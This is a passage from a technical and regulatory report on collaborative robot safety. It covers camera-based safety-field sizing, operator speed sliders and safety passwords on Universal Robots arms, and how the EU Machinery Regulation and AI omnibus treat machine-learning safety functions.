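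The advantage of this is that the robot must still be able to stop for people in every part of the cell, however rarely they go there. A cleaner who comes once a month, and whom the camera never recorded, gets the same calculated stopping distance as a worker who is there all day. If the engineers had instead weighed injury against output in the same calculation, a large enough gain in output could have outweighed it. Experts interviewed for Fraunhofer IPA's *Robot Safety in Industry 4.0* (2025), a survey of 203 people in European industry, wanted risk assessments to focus on likely human behaviour rather than theoretical scenarios. The camera method considers likely behaviour only when calculating output, and still assumes the worst case for safety.

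The disadvantage is that points on the boundary aren't equally safe if one of the formula's assumptions is wrong. The jogger from the previous section approaches the arm at 3 metres per second instead of the assumed 1.6. At 0.5 metres per second the arm takes 0.2 seconds to react and stop, so the 0.60-metre field is 28 centimetres too small. At 1.5 metres per second it takes 0.4 seconds, and the 1.22-metre field is 56 centimetres too small. The faster arm would also hit harder. The cost function scores both settings as equally safe and ranks the faster one higher because it loses less time. A safety engineer concerned about the jogger might accept the 0.88-metre field and its 525 extra lost seconds an hour.

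### What happened in the two cells

In both cells, people spent most of their time in a small area in front of the fixture and rarely entered much of the rest of the zone. For one cell, the engineers report that the safety distance could shrink from 1.744 to 1.435 metres and still meet the separation requirement. Productivity rose by 9% on average across the two cells over the test period.

Whether the smaller field made the cell more dangerous depends on whether the old field was larger than the robot's speed required, which the 9% doesn't show. If the old field was exactly as large as required, the robot had to slow down when the field shrank. With the figures from the example, its top speed would fall from about 2.2 to 1.8 metres per second, so people nearby would be working next to a slower machine. If the old field was larger than required, the robot could keep its speed, but the change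 removed spare distance that had been protecting people. In either case, the smaller field could raise output by reducing the number of stops.

The engineers call their results indicative rather than statistically representative, which seems right for two cells at two companies. Confidentiality agreements kept them from publishing their full data. They describe no comparison cell that kept its old field, so a more experienced crew or an easier product could explain part of the gain. They also don't say how long the proposed fields were in use, which matters because they report that both companies were reluctant to change an approved safety concept.

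### Zones that change while the robot moves

A laboratory had achieved much larger gains four years earlier. In *Enhancing fluency and productivity in human-robot collaboration*, Scalera, Giusti and colleagues (2022) surrounded a Franka Emika arm with virtual safety zones that grew and shrank as it moved. At each check, their controller calculated the quickest stop the motors could make from the arm's current position and speed. It then sized the zones from that stop, counting only the arm's movement towards the person. If a zone touched the person, the arm stopped.

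In a test with a real person walking in and out of the arm's reach, the arm finished a 30-second job in 37.80 seconds using the new method. It took 51.45 seconds with an earlier method from the same line of research, which chose from a short list of possible stopping times, and 96.31 seconds with a fixed zone. The new method cut task time by 26.5% compared with the earlier method and by 60.8% compared with the fixed zone.

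The first of these percentages is weakly supported because it comes from a single trial. Scalera and colleagues also ran 100 simulations of each method, with average times of 12.05 seconds for the new method, 13.08 for the earlier one and 29.21 for the fixed zone. In these simulations, the new method took only about 8% less time than the earlier one, but 59% less than the fixed zone. *An experimental evaluation of robot-stopping approaches for improving fluency in collaborative robotics* (Scalera, Lozer and Gasparetto, 2024) describes a later experiment with 27 volunteers, which also found that adjusting the zones online made collaboration significantly more fluent.

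The fixed zone in the simulations was easy to improve on. It extended 1.583 metres from each part of an arm that can reach only 0.855 metres, so the arm could never move while anyone was within its reach. The simulated person also kept walking into that space, which few factory workers do all day. The Stuttgart engineers, by contrast, started from fields that real companies had already accepted. They did not change the robot's controller and changed each field at most once, whereas Scalera's team recalculated the zones continuously. The two figures also measure different things, task time and output. A 26.5% cut in task time would mean 36% more output, while 9% more output corresponds to a cut of about 8%.

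The simulations also show that the Stuttgart cost function may underestimate the time lost to large fields, because it uses the same *c*ₛ for every stop, whatever the size of the field. The fixed zone stopped the arm only three times per run, against an average of 5.9 times for the online zones, but kept it idle for 61% of the run rather than 8%. Each stop lasted much longer because the person took longer to leave the larger zone.

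Updating zones during operation also changes who sets the balance between speed and caution. An engineer can review one new field, but couldn't review each stop that Scalera's controller works out, since in the simulations it had 5 milliseconds for each one. Somebody would have to approve the algorithm in advance, along with the weights that balance a short stop against sudden jumps in zone size. That calculation doesn't assign a value to injury either. The camera that tracks people would also become part of the safety function. The Stuttgart engineers say their own system would need safety-rated perception if it adapted during operation, and they expect that to be considerably more demanding.

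Other groups are going further. Fraunhofer IFF (2026), a sister institute, describes a project in which the robot's speed adjusts continuously as people approach, with an adaptive risk assessment and prior tests on a virtual copy of the cell. *Dynamic velocity scaling for industrial collaborative robots* (Manzardo, Fraboni and colleagues, 2026) describes an arm whose speed varies with the operator's visual attention, so the operator influences the speed without choosing a setting. It reports an 18% improvement in productivity in a trial with 26 participants.

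### Who approves the new zone

In the two factory cells, the camera had no connection to the robot's controls. It proposed a new safety field, which the safety engineer reviewed. If the engineer accepted it, the new field went into an updated risk assessment and through the usual acceptance tests. A camera error could lead to a poor recommendation, but the laser scanner would still stop the robot. The participating companies required this separation before they allowed the camera into a working cell.

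The engineer who signs is responsible for the choice, but others have already narrowed it by listing the candidate fields and estimating what a stop costs. The proposal compares the old and new configurations by cost, cycle time and use of space. An engineer who wants to know what would happen to someone jogging has to work that out separately, and may have to explain to a production manager why the recommended field isn't good enough. The workers whose movements supply the data have no role in the procedure as the engineers describe it.

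### Why companies leave an approved cell alone

Fraunhofer's engineers found no test customers beyond the two companies, and even those needed considerable persuading. Firms worried about data protection, since the camera films people at work. They also didn't want to change a safety concept that had already passed acceptance testing, because any change requires a new risk assessment.

A 2025 survey of German integrators by Thomas Bauernhansl, Marco Huber and Werner Kraus suggests that this reluctance is common. According to *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, 75% of respondents said that safety standards limit the performance of collaborative robots, and 66% said that safety-relevant data would help them with risk assessment. Only 32% thought it worthwhile to use such data to reassess a cell that was already running. Risk assessment, which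 respondents regarded as slow and largely subjective, directly accounted for 43.8% of the implementation problems they reported. Kraus is also one of the five engineers who wrote the camera study, which cites these percentages without giving the number of respondents, so they are a rough indication of integrators' views rather than a precise measurement.

The survey attributes the gap between 66% and 32% to a lack of convincing examples from practice. Cost is at least as plausible a reason. Experts interviewed by Fraunhofer IPA said that in large companies, complying with safety rules can take more than 20% of the engineering effort for a robot without a fence. An integrator can charge for that work when it builds the cell, but reopening the assessment later means paying for some of it again and interrupting production. A new assessment could also reveal that the brakes have worn or that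 the old field was too small, and the employer would then have to slow the robot down. Better tools could reduce the expense. *CARA* (El-Shamouty, Sompura and Jacobs, 2024) describes Fraunhofer IPA software that automates part of the risk assessment.

Reluctance to reassess offers some protection, since it discourages managers from shrinking a field to meet a deadline, but it also discourages changes that would make a cell safer. As a result, a cell can keep running on the integrator's first estimate, made before anyone had seen the traffic, for years after the integrator has left.

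The camera study recommends choosing the best field at the planning stage, before there is an approved assessment to reopen. Its own findings make this difficult. The method needs traffic data that don't exist until the cell is running, and the engineers doubt that a good field for one cell would suit another, because traffic differed so much between two similar cells. A company could film the workstation before the robot arrives, but people may take different routes once a moving arm is beside them.

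## What an operator can and cannot change on a collaborative arm

Once a cell has passed its acceptance tests, people mostly adjust it on a touchscreen. Universal Robots supplies its arms with a teach pendant, a handheld screen with an emergency stop button. On arms running its PolyScope 5 software, that screen has two sliders that affect speed. One slows the running program, and the operator may move it during work. The other selects a set of safety limits and needs a password.

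The table covers the main controls and draws on two Universal Robots manuals. The *UR3e User Manual* (2026) describes PolyScope 5, and the *UR15 PolyScope X User Manual* (2026) describes the company's newer software.

| Control | What it does | Who is meant to hold it | What guards it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed slider | Slows the running program | Operator | Nothing, though a setting can hide it |
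| Task program | Sets the path, speeds and payload | Programmer | Mode password |
| Safety limits | Cap speed, force, momentum and stopping distance | Integrator | Safety password |
| Preset slider (PolyScope 5) | Fills in a full set of limits | Integrator | Safety password |
| Manual high speed (PolyScope X) | Lifts the 250 mm/s limit for a while | Holder of the safety password | Safety password and enabling device |
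| Recovery limits | Restrict the arm after a violation | Manufacturer | Nobody else can change them |
| Safety checksum | Shows whether the limits have changed | Operator, who reads it | The software computes it |

### The speed slider

The speed slider sets how fast the program runs, up to 100% of the speed the programmer set. Universal Robots' *Operational Mode* lists the slider as available in both manual mode, for programming, and automatic mode, for production.

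Not every operator sees the speed slider. In *Change jog speed while in automatic mode*, a thread on the Universal Robots forum, Tor describes a customer who found an arm too fast when steering it by hand, and asks whether a program always runs at full speed. The reply quotes the manual, which says that the slider lets the operator change the speed of a running program and that a tick box in the settings shows or hides it. Whoever sets up the screen therefore decides whether the operator has this choice. Universal Robots' *Setting the speed slider inside program* explains that a program or an external signal can also set the slider, so its position may not reflect what the operator wanted.

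Suppose the programmer has set the arm's speed to 1.0 metre per second. If the operator moves the speed slider to 75%, output falls from 514 to 450 parts an hour and the stopping distance shrinks from 30 to 19 centimetres. This gives people some extra distance, but the integrator still has to plan the cell for 30 centimetres because the next person can push the slider back to 100%.

### The limits behind the password

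The integrator sets safety functions that cap the speed of the tool and the elbow, the force the arm can exert, its momentum, and the time and distance it needs to stop. The UR15 has 23 configurable safety functions, all built to PL d, the level that ISO usually requires for arms of this size. Universal Robots makes the integrator responsible for choosing the values based on the risk assessment and for making sure nobody modifies the safety measures afterwards.

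Some of these limits reduce speed indirectly. If the integrator sets a stopping time of 300 milliseconds, the controller slows the arm so that it can always stop within that time. The arm at the bench takes 0.1 seconds to react and then brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared, so this setting would limit it to 0.5 metres per second. The operator could not exceed that speed, even with the speed slider at 100%.

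An integrator can store two sets of limits, normal and reduced, and have a laser scanner switch to the reduced set when someone approaches. The switch can take up to 500 milliseconds. In that time a person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 80 centimetres, so an integrator who treats the change as instant will place the scanner's field too close to the arm.

A force limit also doesn't rule out high forces. Universal Robots warns that, despite the limit, the arm can exert high forces at low speed when it is almost fully stretched or when the tool moves close to the base. The safety system doesn't monitor the gripper either. An integrator who enters a force from the pain tables still has to consider the arm's posture and the tool attached to it.

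On PolyScope 5, the integrator can type in each limit or use the preset slider, which runs from "Most Restricted" to "Least Restricted". The company calls the preset values "only suggestions" that do not replace a risk assessment. But presets are convenient, and an integrator short of time may pick one that lets the arm meet its cycle time and then write the risk assessment to fit it. The manual for PolyScope X describes separate fields for the limits and no preset slider, so the integrator at least has to look at each number.

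Manufacturers can also hand over choices that they used to make themselves. On Universal Robots arms, one safety function limits how hard the wrist joints can push, so that the arm doesn't trap anything between its wrist, its load and its lower arm. The function is on by default, but integrators have been able to switch it off since version 5.25 of PolyScope 5 and version 10.12 of PolyScope X. Without it, the arm can push harder in jobs that need force, and the integrator has to prevent the trapping some other way.

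### Who knows the password

PolyScope X has three passwords. One switches between manual and automatic mode, another unlocks the safety settings, and the third protects network and system settings. An employer can therefore let a technician edit programs without letting them raise a speed limit. But all three passwords can be the same, which a small firm with one technician may find easier.

The safety password gives access to everything in the safety menu, so someone who needs it to correct the position of a tool can also double the permitted speed. On PolyScope 5, the installer has to create this password before changing any safety setting. PolyScope X comes with a default password, which Universal Robots prints in the manual. The company says the default administrator password won't unlock the screens it protects until someone changes it, but states no such condition for the safety password.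 It warns that failing to set password protection can lead to injury or death, and says access should be limited to "persons who understand the effect of changes".

These protections only work if the employer maintains them. If the night shift knows the password because the integrator wrote it inside the control cabinet, operators can in practice change the integrator's settings. Network access provides another way to reach those settings. PolyScope X disables remote services by default, and Mattalian (2026), in *Universal Robots Embeds New Accessibility Features, Cybersecurity Platforms*, reports that Universal Robots is building security features into its next generation of robots.

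### When a program exceeds a limit

If the safety limit is 1.0 metre per second and a programmer enters 1.5, the controller first slows or stops the arm to try to keep it within the limit. If the arm exceeds the limit anyway, the safety system immediately cuts power to the motors, which is known as a Category 0 stop. An ordinary safeguard stop, such as one triggered by a laser scanner, keeps the motors powered so work can resume quickly.

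After a violation, somebody has to restart the safety system. If the arm is still outside one of its limits, it starts in recovery mode, in which it can't run programs. A person has to move it back by hand or with the on-screen controls, with speed limited to 250 millimetres per second and force to 100 newtons. Universal Robots fixes these recovery limits, and neither the integrator nor the employer can change them. But recovery mode disables the limits on where the arm may go, because the arm couldn't leave the forbidden position otherwise. The person moving the arm therefore has to watch for obstacles that the safety system would normally keep it away from.

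Each time a badly tuned program violates a limit, the arm stops and production is interrupted. A technician who has restarted the arm four times in a morning can fix the program, which may take an hour, or raise the limit, which takes a few minutes with the password. Frequent stops also create more troubleshooting, which often led people to defeat safeguards in the German survey.

### What the checksum can reveal

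The arm loses power while someone changes a limit, and that person must inspect the new values in a pop-up window and confirm them before the arm will run again. The software then displays a new safety checksum, a four- or eight-digit code in the corner of the screen. Universal Robots asks integrators to include in the manual an instruction for operators to check that the safety configuration is as expected before working near the robot, for example by looking at the checksum.

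The operator can't set the limits but is supposed to notice when someone else has changed them. This works only if the operator knows the correct code, so the employer needs to display it somewhere other than on the robot. An operator who finds a different code also needs the authority to refuse to start the cell, because otherwise they would know the arm has become more dangerous but be unable to act on it.

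The software computes the checksum from the safety settings alone. Moving the speed slider, rewriting the path or changing the payload in the program does not change it. The checksum should also return to its old value if someone raises a safety limit for the night shift and restores it in the morning, so a supervisor who reads the checksum only at the start of the day would miss the change.

### Manual mode and the 250 mm/s limit

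Programming often puts a person within reach of the moving arm. In manual mode, the arm normally runs at reduced speed, and the programmer holds a three-position switch called an enabling device. The arm moves only while the programmer keeps the switch in the middle position. It stops if the programmer lets go, and also if they squeeze hard, as a frightened person may do.

With an enabling device configured, PolyScope X limits the tool and elbow to 250 millimetres per second in manual mode. The UR15 can reach about 5 metres per second. If a programmer needs half a second to notice a wrong movement and release the switch, the arm travels 12.5 centimetres at the reduced speed and about 2.5 metres at full speed, before any braking. The lower speed gives the person a realistic chance to react, but it doesn't limit force, so a slow arm can still crush a hand against a fixture.

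A person with the safety password can allow manual high speed, which lets the arm exceed the usual limit of 250 millimetres per second while someone tests a program at closer to its production pace. According to Universal Robots' *Three Position*, the limit returns if nobody touches the enabling device for five minutes. The company advises using safety limits to restrict where the arm can move in this mode. Manual high speed helps reveal faults that appear only at speed, but it also allows the fastest manual movements during the kind of work that already produces many accidents.

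Other manufacturers use the same number. Doosan Robotics' *Manual Mode* attributes a limit of less than 250 millimetres per second to "Robot Safety Regulations". When a person guides the arm by hand, Doosan applies whatever limits the integrator has set, while Universal Robots tells integrators to set 250 millimetres per second for straight-line guiding unless the risk assessment shows a higher speed is acceptable.

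The limit of 250 millimetres per second is much older than either company's arms. It appears to come from the American robot standard of 1986, which capped the speed for teaching at 10 inches per second, or 254 millimetres, later rounded to 250 in metric. Engineers at the time were thinking of heavy industrial robots in fenced areas that technicians entered only to program them. An inspector could check the limit without knowing the robot's mass or braking distance. Because the limit ignores those differences, the same speed applies to a light arm holding a plastic cap and a UR15 carrying 17.5 kilograms.

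The 2025 revision of ISO 10218 kept manual reduced speed but made robots' compliance with it more reliable. In KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* (2024), an interview with two specialists at a supplier of robot controls, Christian Leng says the draft had clarified that Class II robots must safely monitor their speed in this mode. Manufacturers of these robots can no longer rely on the ordinary motion software to keep the arm slow. Even a monitored limit has some tolerance. Universal Robots gives its speed limit an accuracy of 50 millimetres per second, which is a fifth of the 250 millimetres per second allowed in this mode.

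### Free choices and production targets

Around 1990, Waldemar Karwowski and Mansour Rahimi ran experiments in which people picked the robot speed they judged safe. People base such judgements on what they can see, such as the arm's size and speed, but they can't see the controller's reaction time or the wear on the brakes. Two arms moving at 1 metre per second look alike, though the arm at the bench needs 30 centimetres to stop and the harder-braking arm in the separation example needs only 20. An experienced worker's sense of a safe speed is useful evidence about comfort, but it doesn't replace a stopping test.

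An employer's production target limits how far the operator can slow the arm, even if the employer allows any slider setting. If the target is 500 parts an hour, each cycle can last at most 7.2 seconds, so the arm has to run at 94% or more. The operator can then reduce the stopping distance only from 30 centimetres to 27. With a target of 350 parts, the operator could go as low as 48%. These figures assume that the arm never stops and the worker never pauses. With a few minutes of stoppages an hour, the higher target would be out of reach at any setting.

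A log of slider positions would therefore be poor evidence of what workers prefer. If everyone at this bench runs the arm at 100%, they may like the speed, or they may be making up time lost to a jammed part. To find out, a researcher would have to let people choose the speed while holding their pay and workload constant, then repeat the test with a target. The 2026 trial in which an arm's speed followed the operator's visual attention didn't test this.

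The evidence on defeated safeguards is closer to real working conditions. In 2006, the German accident insurers published a survey estimating that people had defeated about 37% of the protective devices on metalworking machines. Their later survey, described in the first section, estimated that safeguards had been defeated on 27.2% of machines. The first figure covers devices in one industry and the second covers machines of all kinds, so the lower number doesn't show an improvement. But both suggest that the practice is common.

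Workers who bypass a guard to clear a jam may want to finish the job, avoid a reprimand or go home on time, so those figures don't show that workers like danger. If the guard stops the machine for ten minutes and the target doesn't allow for the delay, the employer is in effect penalizing workers for using the guard.

On a Universal Robots arm, an operator under pressure to catch up with an order can legitimately move the slider to 100%, and a programmer can write a faster program within the permitted range. The European rule discussed in the next section forbids raising a safety limit beyond the range that the risk assessment covers if doing so could create a hazard. Raising the limit also changes the checksum, which the other two changes do not.

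### What American standards ask of the employer

The employer sets the target and decides who gets the passwords. Part 3 of the current US standard for industrial robots, ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025, covers the employer's duties, so an employer can't rely on the integrator's risk assessment alone.

The manuals from Universal Robots show what this work involves for one arm. Someone has to manage the passwords, test the safety functions regularly, train staff to free a trapped person, which can take two or more people, and repeat the commissioning tests after any modification. These tests include pressing the emergency stops, triggering the safeguards and checking that the enabling device holds the arm to reduced speed. Every suspended safeguard has to be working again before the cell returns to automatic mode.

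An employer can avoid periodic stopping tests if the integrator turns on the robot's limit for stopping time or stopping distance. The robot then monitors its own stopping performance, but the controller may slow the arm to stay within the limit. Without these limits, the arm may run faster, but the employer has to keep testing whether it still stops as quickly as the risk assessment assumed. An employer that skips those tests gets the faster arm's output without checking that the arm still stops safely.

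R15.08-3-2026, the third and final part of the American R15.08 series on mobile robots, covers the employer's responsibilities during daily operation, according to Automation World's *New ANSI Standard Completes Industrial Mobile Robot Safety Series* (2026). Daily operation matters more for mobile robots than for fixed arms because an integrator can measure the space around a bench once, but employers keep rearranging the aisles that mobile robots drive through. A pallet left at a corner can hide a person until the robot is too close to stop, even if nobody has changed its speed settings. The employer then has to move the pallet or slow the robot, since the integrator may be far away.

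## The European Union's rule on changing safety settings

European product law gives most safety duties to the manufacturer, while the American standards divide them between integrators and employers. From 20 January 2027, when Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, the Machinery Regulation, replaces a 2006 directive, European law will also restrict later changes to a machine, whoever makes them. Machines that reached the market under the directive before then may stay on sale.

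Point 1.2.1(d) of Annex III, the European Union's list of safety requirements for the design of machinery, requires the manufacturer to set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. It also bars operators and the machine itself from making hazardous changes to the settings, even while the machine is still learning.

A hypothetical robot arm hands parts to a worker at a bench. A neural network plans its movements, and a slider on the screen runs from "gentler", where the arm reaches 0.5 metres per second, to "faster", where it reaches 1.0. A separate safety function stops the arm if it exceeds 1.0. The manufacturer sells the arm complete, with a gripper and a task program.

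### Which changes the rule forbids

Many real robot arms leave the factory without a gripper or an assigned task. EU law classes such an arm as partly completed machinery, because it can't perform a specific application until someone builds it into a cell. The integrator who builds the cell usually counts as its manufacturer and has to assess its risks. An employer who builds a cell for its own use also counts as a manufacturer. In the example, one company does the whole task.

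The more sensible reading of point 1.2.1(d) is that the manufacturer assesses every position of the slider, and the rule forbids hazardous changes beyond that range. A very strict reading could forbid the slider altogether, because a faster arm takes longer to stop and so raising the speed always adds a little risk. But other requirements assume that people will adjust machines. If a machine works under varying conditions, its design must let people select and adjust those conditions safely and reliably. A machine may also reserve certain functions for certain categories of operator, as a password does.

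Another passage in point 1.2.1 requires manufacturers to prevent such changes, so a warning in the manual isn't enough. The legal definition of an operator includes technicians and fitters, so the rule still covers someone with the safety password. If the risk assessment covered speeds only up to 1.0 metre per second, but anyone with the password can enter 1.5, the manufacturer has to explain how the design prevents a hazardous change. An integrator who hands over a finished cell with its safety password faces the same question.

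The EU's order of protective measures applies to the slider too. If the fast end of the slider is too dangerous for the bench, the manufacturer should first make the arm lighter, round the gripper's edges or lower the top speed, and then add a laser scanner. A sticker advising caution at "faster" can address only the risk that remains.

These rules do not set a top speed. The manufacturer decides whether a risk needs further reduction, and the law allows for cases where the state of the art prevents a machine from fully meeting every objective. One company could cap its speed slider at 0.8 metres per second and another at 1.0, and both could comply. Most will take their figures from the ISO standards, so the committee's walking speed and pain limits still influence the top speeds they choose.

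The manufacturer's assessment has to include misuse that results from "readily predictable human behaviour", such as a worker with a quota leaving the slider at "faster" all shift. The intermediate positions need attention too, because a neural network may produce a different path at each setting, whereas an ordinary program follows the same path at half speed. With 10 slider positions and 20 kinds of part, there are 200 combinations to consider, without counting the different ways people in the cell might move.

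The slider can also reduce fatigue and stress. The Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to reduce both as far as possible, allowing for differences in people's strength and stamina and avoiding a work rate set by the machine. An arm that delivers a part every 7 seconds sets the worker's pace, but with the slider a tired worker can stretch the cycle to 10 seconds. However, this requirement concerns the design of the machine, and an employer can defeat its purpose by hiding the slider or setting a target that workers can meet only by choosing "faster". The regulation leaves the protection of workers who use machines largely to other laws, including those of the member states.

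### What the machine has to record

The new rules should make it easier to detect a temporary change to a safety limit. The safety checksum can miss such a change once someone restores the old value. A machine must collect evidence of any intervention in its software, legitimate or not, and of any change to the software or its configuration. The manufacturer must also provide for a log of interventions and of the safety software versions uploaded after the sale, covering five years from each upload. For machines with self-evolving behaviour, data on the decisions of software-based safety systems must remain available for one year.

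It's less clear whether these logs will include the slider's position. Moving the slider within the assessed range may count as ordinary use rather than an intervention or a change of configuration. A careful manufacturer would record the position anyway, because after an accident it could help show whether the arm was operating within the risk assessment.

The two retention rules are there so that national authorities can request the data and check whether a machine complies. They give workers no right to see it. An authority can also act against a machine that meets every requirement but still presents a risk, and can order the manufacturer to correct, withdraw or recall it. Even after a machine is sold, regulators can therefore reject the manufacturer's balance between speed and caution, although they are unlikely to look at most machines.

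The European Commission is preparing a non-binding guide to the new law. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that the Commission's expert group approved four chapters on 5 November 2026. One explains two other parts of point 1.2.1, on resistance to outside interference and on the five-year logs. None of the four covers point (d), so two months before the rule applies, manufacturers have no official explanation of which settings it lets people change. IBF Solutions also reports that EN 50742, a technical standard on protecting software and data against corruption, has reached its final draft.

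### When responsibility moves to someone else

Under Article 18, a person who makes a "substantial modification" to a machine takes over the manufacturer's obligations for it, or for the affected part of a larger installation. That person must reassess the machine and declare on their own responsibility that it complies. Private individuals who modify a machine for their own use are exempt.

The definition covers only changes that are made after the machine has reached the market or entered service and that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan. The change must create a new hazard or increase an existing risk. It must also require either new guards or protective devices that can't be added without altering the safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

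Moving the slider doesn't meet this definition, because the manufacturer supplied the slider for people to move. The manufacturer took responsibility for the machine's compliance, including at the fastest setting, when it signed the EU declaration of conformity, so it can't treat an employer who selects that setting as the maker of a new machine. No court has tested this reading, since the law doesn't apply yet, but the reading follows closely from the text.

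The manufacturer's responsibility has limits, because it assumes that people install and maintain the arm properly. If the employer lets the brakes wear out, "faster" may become dangerous even though the original range was sound. The manufacturer might also restrict "faster" in the instructions to cells with a laser scanner. But someone will foreseeably use it without one, so it would be safer to block the fast end of the range until the arm detects a working scanner.

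The table applies the definition to several changes to the arm. The last column lists who would probably have the manufacturer's duties for the changed machine, which is a separate question from who pays compensation after an injury.

| Change | Did the manufacturer plan for it? | Who probably has the manufacturer's duties |
|---|---|---|
| An operator moves the slider to "faster" | Yes | Original manufacturer |
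| The manufacturer sends a planned update that changes how the arm moves | Yes | Original manufacturer |
| The employer raises the limit to 1.5 m/s, which requires a new scanner connected to the safety controls | No | Employer |
| The employer raises the limit to 1.5 m/s, and a plain fence is enough protection | No | Nobody new |
| A distributor raises the limit to 1.5 m/s before delivery | No | Distributor |
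| The employer retrains the network with a tool the manufacturer supplied for the purpose | Yes | Original manufacturer |
| The employer retrains the network with its own software | No | Employer, if the result requires new protective devices of the kind described above |

In the case with the fence, the employer doubles the arm's stopping distance from 30 to 60 centimetres without becoming its manufacturer, because a plain fence sends no signal and can be added without altering the safety control system. An employer whose cell needs a scanner can't avoid becoming the manufacturer by leaving it out, because the definition depends on what the change requires, not on what the employer installs. In either case, the employer still has duties under workplace safety laws.

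Distributors and importers face a stricter test under Article 17. They take on the manufacturer's duties if they modify a product in a way that might affect its compliance, even if the change requires no new guards. A dealer who raises a robot's speed limit for a customer may therefore take on duties that the customer would have avoided by making the same change after buying the robot.

Retraining is harder to judge than a new speed limit because its effects may not be obvious. Suppose the employer's engineers retrain the network on their own parts, and the arm's elbow then swings out to one side. The separate safety function still caps the arm's speed at 1.0 metre per second. If the scanner's field still covers the elbow's new path, the cell needs no new protective device, and the employer doesn't become the manufacturer. If the elbow reaches past the field, the cell may need a second scanner,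 and the employer may have made a substantial modification without changing a safety setting.

A manufacturer that supplies a retraining tool has to cover customers' likely uses of it in its risk assessment. The European Union expects risk assessments to cover software updates foreseen at the time of sale and risks from the intended evolution of a machine's behaviour. Manufacturers therefore have a reason to lock the network or allow retraining only within narrow bounds. Some might also be tempted to leave retraining out of their plans and blame the customer later, though they still have to assess reasonably foreseeable misuse.

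The Commission's guide could settle some of these cases, but they are proving difficult. The Machinery Regulation Editorial Group's *Status report following Editorial Group meeting on 09.04.2026* (2026) records two meetings on substantial modification, with "slow progress". None of the four chapters approved in November covers substantial modification.

### When a certifier has to take part

Most industrial robots don't have to be checked by a certifier. They aren't on the list of machinery that needs special procedures, so the manufacturer assesses its own product and declares that it complies. Although it has the strongest interest in selling the machine, the European Union reasons that the manufacturer knows the design and production process best.

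Certifiers (notified bodies) must take part in the assessment when a safety component or embedded system has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches ensuring safety functions". They can examine a design, audit the manufacturer's whole quality system or check each unit. According to minutes from the Machinery Expert Group (2026), manufacturers in this category cannot certify their own products.

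The network that plans the arm's movements doesn't normally fall into this category, because the separate speed limit protects the worker. But the manufacturer could replace the laser scanner with a second neural network that recognises people in camera images and slows the arm. That network would ensure a safety function, and a certifier would have to assess it if its behaviour also counted as self-evolving.

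Even then, the certifier doesn't have to assess the whole arm. In the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs) related to Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2026), the certifiers agreed to assess only such embedded systems, not the rest of the machine. A certifier might therefore test how reliably the second network recognises a kneeling worker without judging whether 1.0 metre per second is a sensible top speed for the bench.

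### What "self-evolving" covers

EU law doesn't define "self-evolving behaviour". On a narrow reading, the term covers only systems that keep learning after the sale, so a network that the manufacturer trains and then freezes wouldn't count, however complicated. The wording supports this reading, and so does the law's preamble, which describes machines that can learn to perform new actions. Intertek (2025), a testing company, favours a broader reading that includes models trained before the sale. Testing companies would benefit from that reading because they sell outside assessments, which more machines would then need.

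There is still a reasonable argument for the broad reading. One of the European Union's grounds for adding new categories to the stricter list is uncertainty about how to assess their risks. A frozen network can create that uncertainty too, because an engineer can't read its rules line by line and may not know which camera image will confuse it. But a certifier can at least test a frozen network knowing that customers will get the same one. Some cases fall in between, such as a network that is frozen on each robot but that the manufacturer retrains and replaces every month.

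For the second network in the example, the effect of the narrow reading depends on how the manufacturer sells it. If it sells the camera and network separately as a device for detecting people, they fall into another listed category. The manufacturer may certify that device without outside help only if it fully applies harmonised standards covering all the relevant requirements. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an article from a French occupational-risk organisation, notes that no harmonised standards for AI exist under the Machinery Regulation yet. An outside certifier would therefore probably have to take part anyway. If the arm's manufacturer builds the same frozen network into its own product, that category doesn't apply, and the company could certify the arm without outside help. The dispute therefore matters most for safety systems that robot makers build for their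 own machines.

The Machinery Regulation Editorial Group, which is writing the guide, hasn't settled the question either. In April 2026, it reported a "wide variety of positions" on AI safety functions. IBF Solutions says the group still hadn't fully approved a draft by October.

### How the 2026 AI omnibus treats machinery

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI omnibus, changed where the rules for AI in machines come from. It amended the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, which lists product laws in its Annex I. High-risk AI systems in products under Section A of that annex must meet the AI Act's requirements directly, while for products under Section B, most of the requirements come through the product's own law. Machinery has been in Section B since 27 July 2026.

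The Commission must now add the requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules it adopts under powers from the Parliament and the Council. These acts must apply by 2 August 2028 and reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as risk management, training data, human oversight, monitoring after the sale and reporting of serious incidents. Either the Parliament or the Council can block a delegated act by objecting within two months, so the final content and timing are uncertain. Until the EU recognises AI standards under the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers may rely on those it recognises under the AI Act.

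These requirements will cover only high-risk systems. An AI component of a machine is high-risk if it is a safety component and the product needs third-party assessment. The dispute over "self-evolving" therefore also affects whether the requirements apply. If a frozen network in the arm doesn't need third-party assessment, it may not count as high-risk, and the requirements wouldn't cover it.

The omnibus also changed the AI Act's definition of a safety component. Systems that companies use solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, convenience or automation no longer count. This exemption does not cover AI systems whose failure would endanger health and safety, even if, like the network behind the slider, they mainly help a robot arm finish sooner.

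The network's status then depends on what happens when it fails. Suppose it suddenly sends the arm towards the worker at full speed. If the separate safety function stops the arm in time, the failure endangers nobody and the exemption probably applies. If the manufacturer left out that function because the network normally keeps to a safe speed, the failure could injure someone, so the network is a safety component however the manufacturer describes it.

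The word "gentler" could imply a safety function even with a separate limit. Under the new definition, a component fulfils a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people. A manufacturer that advertises "gentler" as the setting that protects workers can't easily claim that the slider has nothing to do with safety. The claim is easier to defend if "gentler" means only that the arm handles fragile parts with care. The provider determines the intended purpose, so much may depend on the manual. The Machinery Regulation forbids sales literature that contradicts the instructions on health and safety.

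### What industry and the unions wanted

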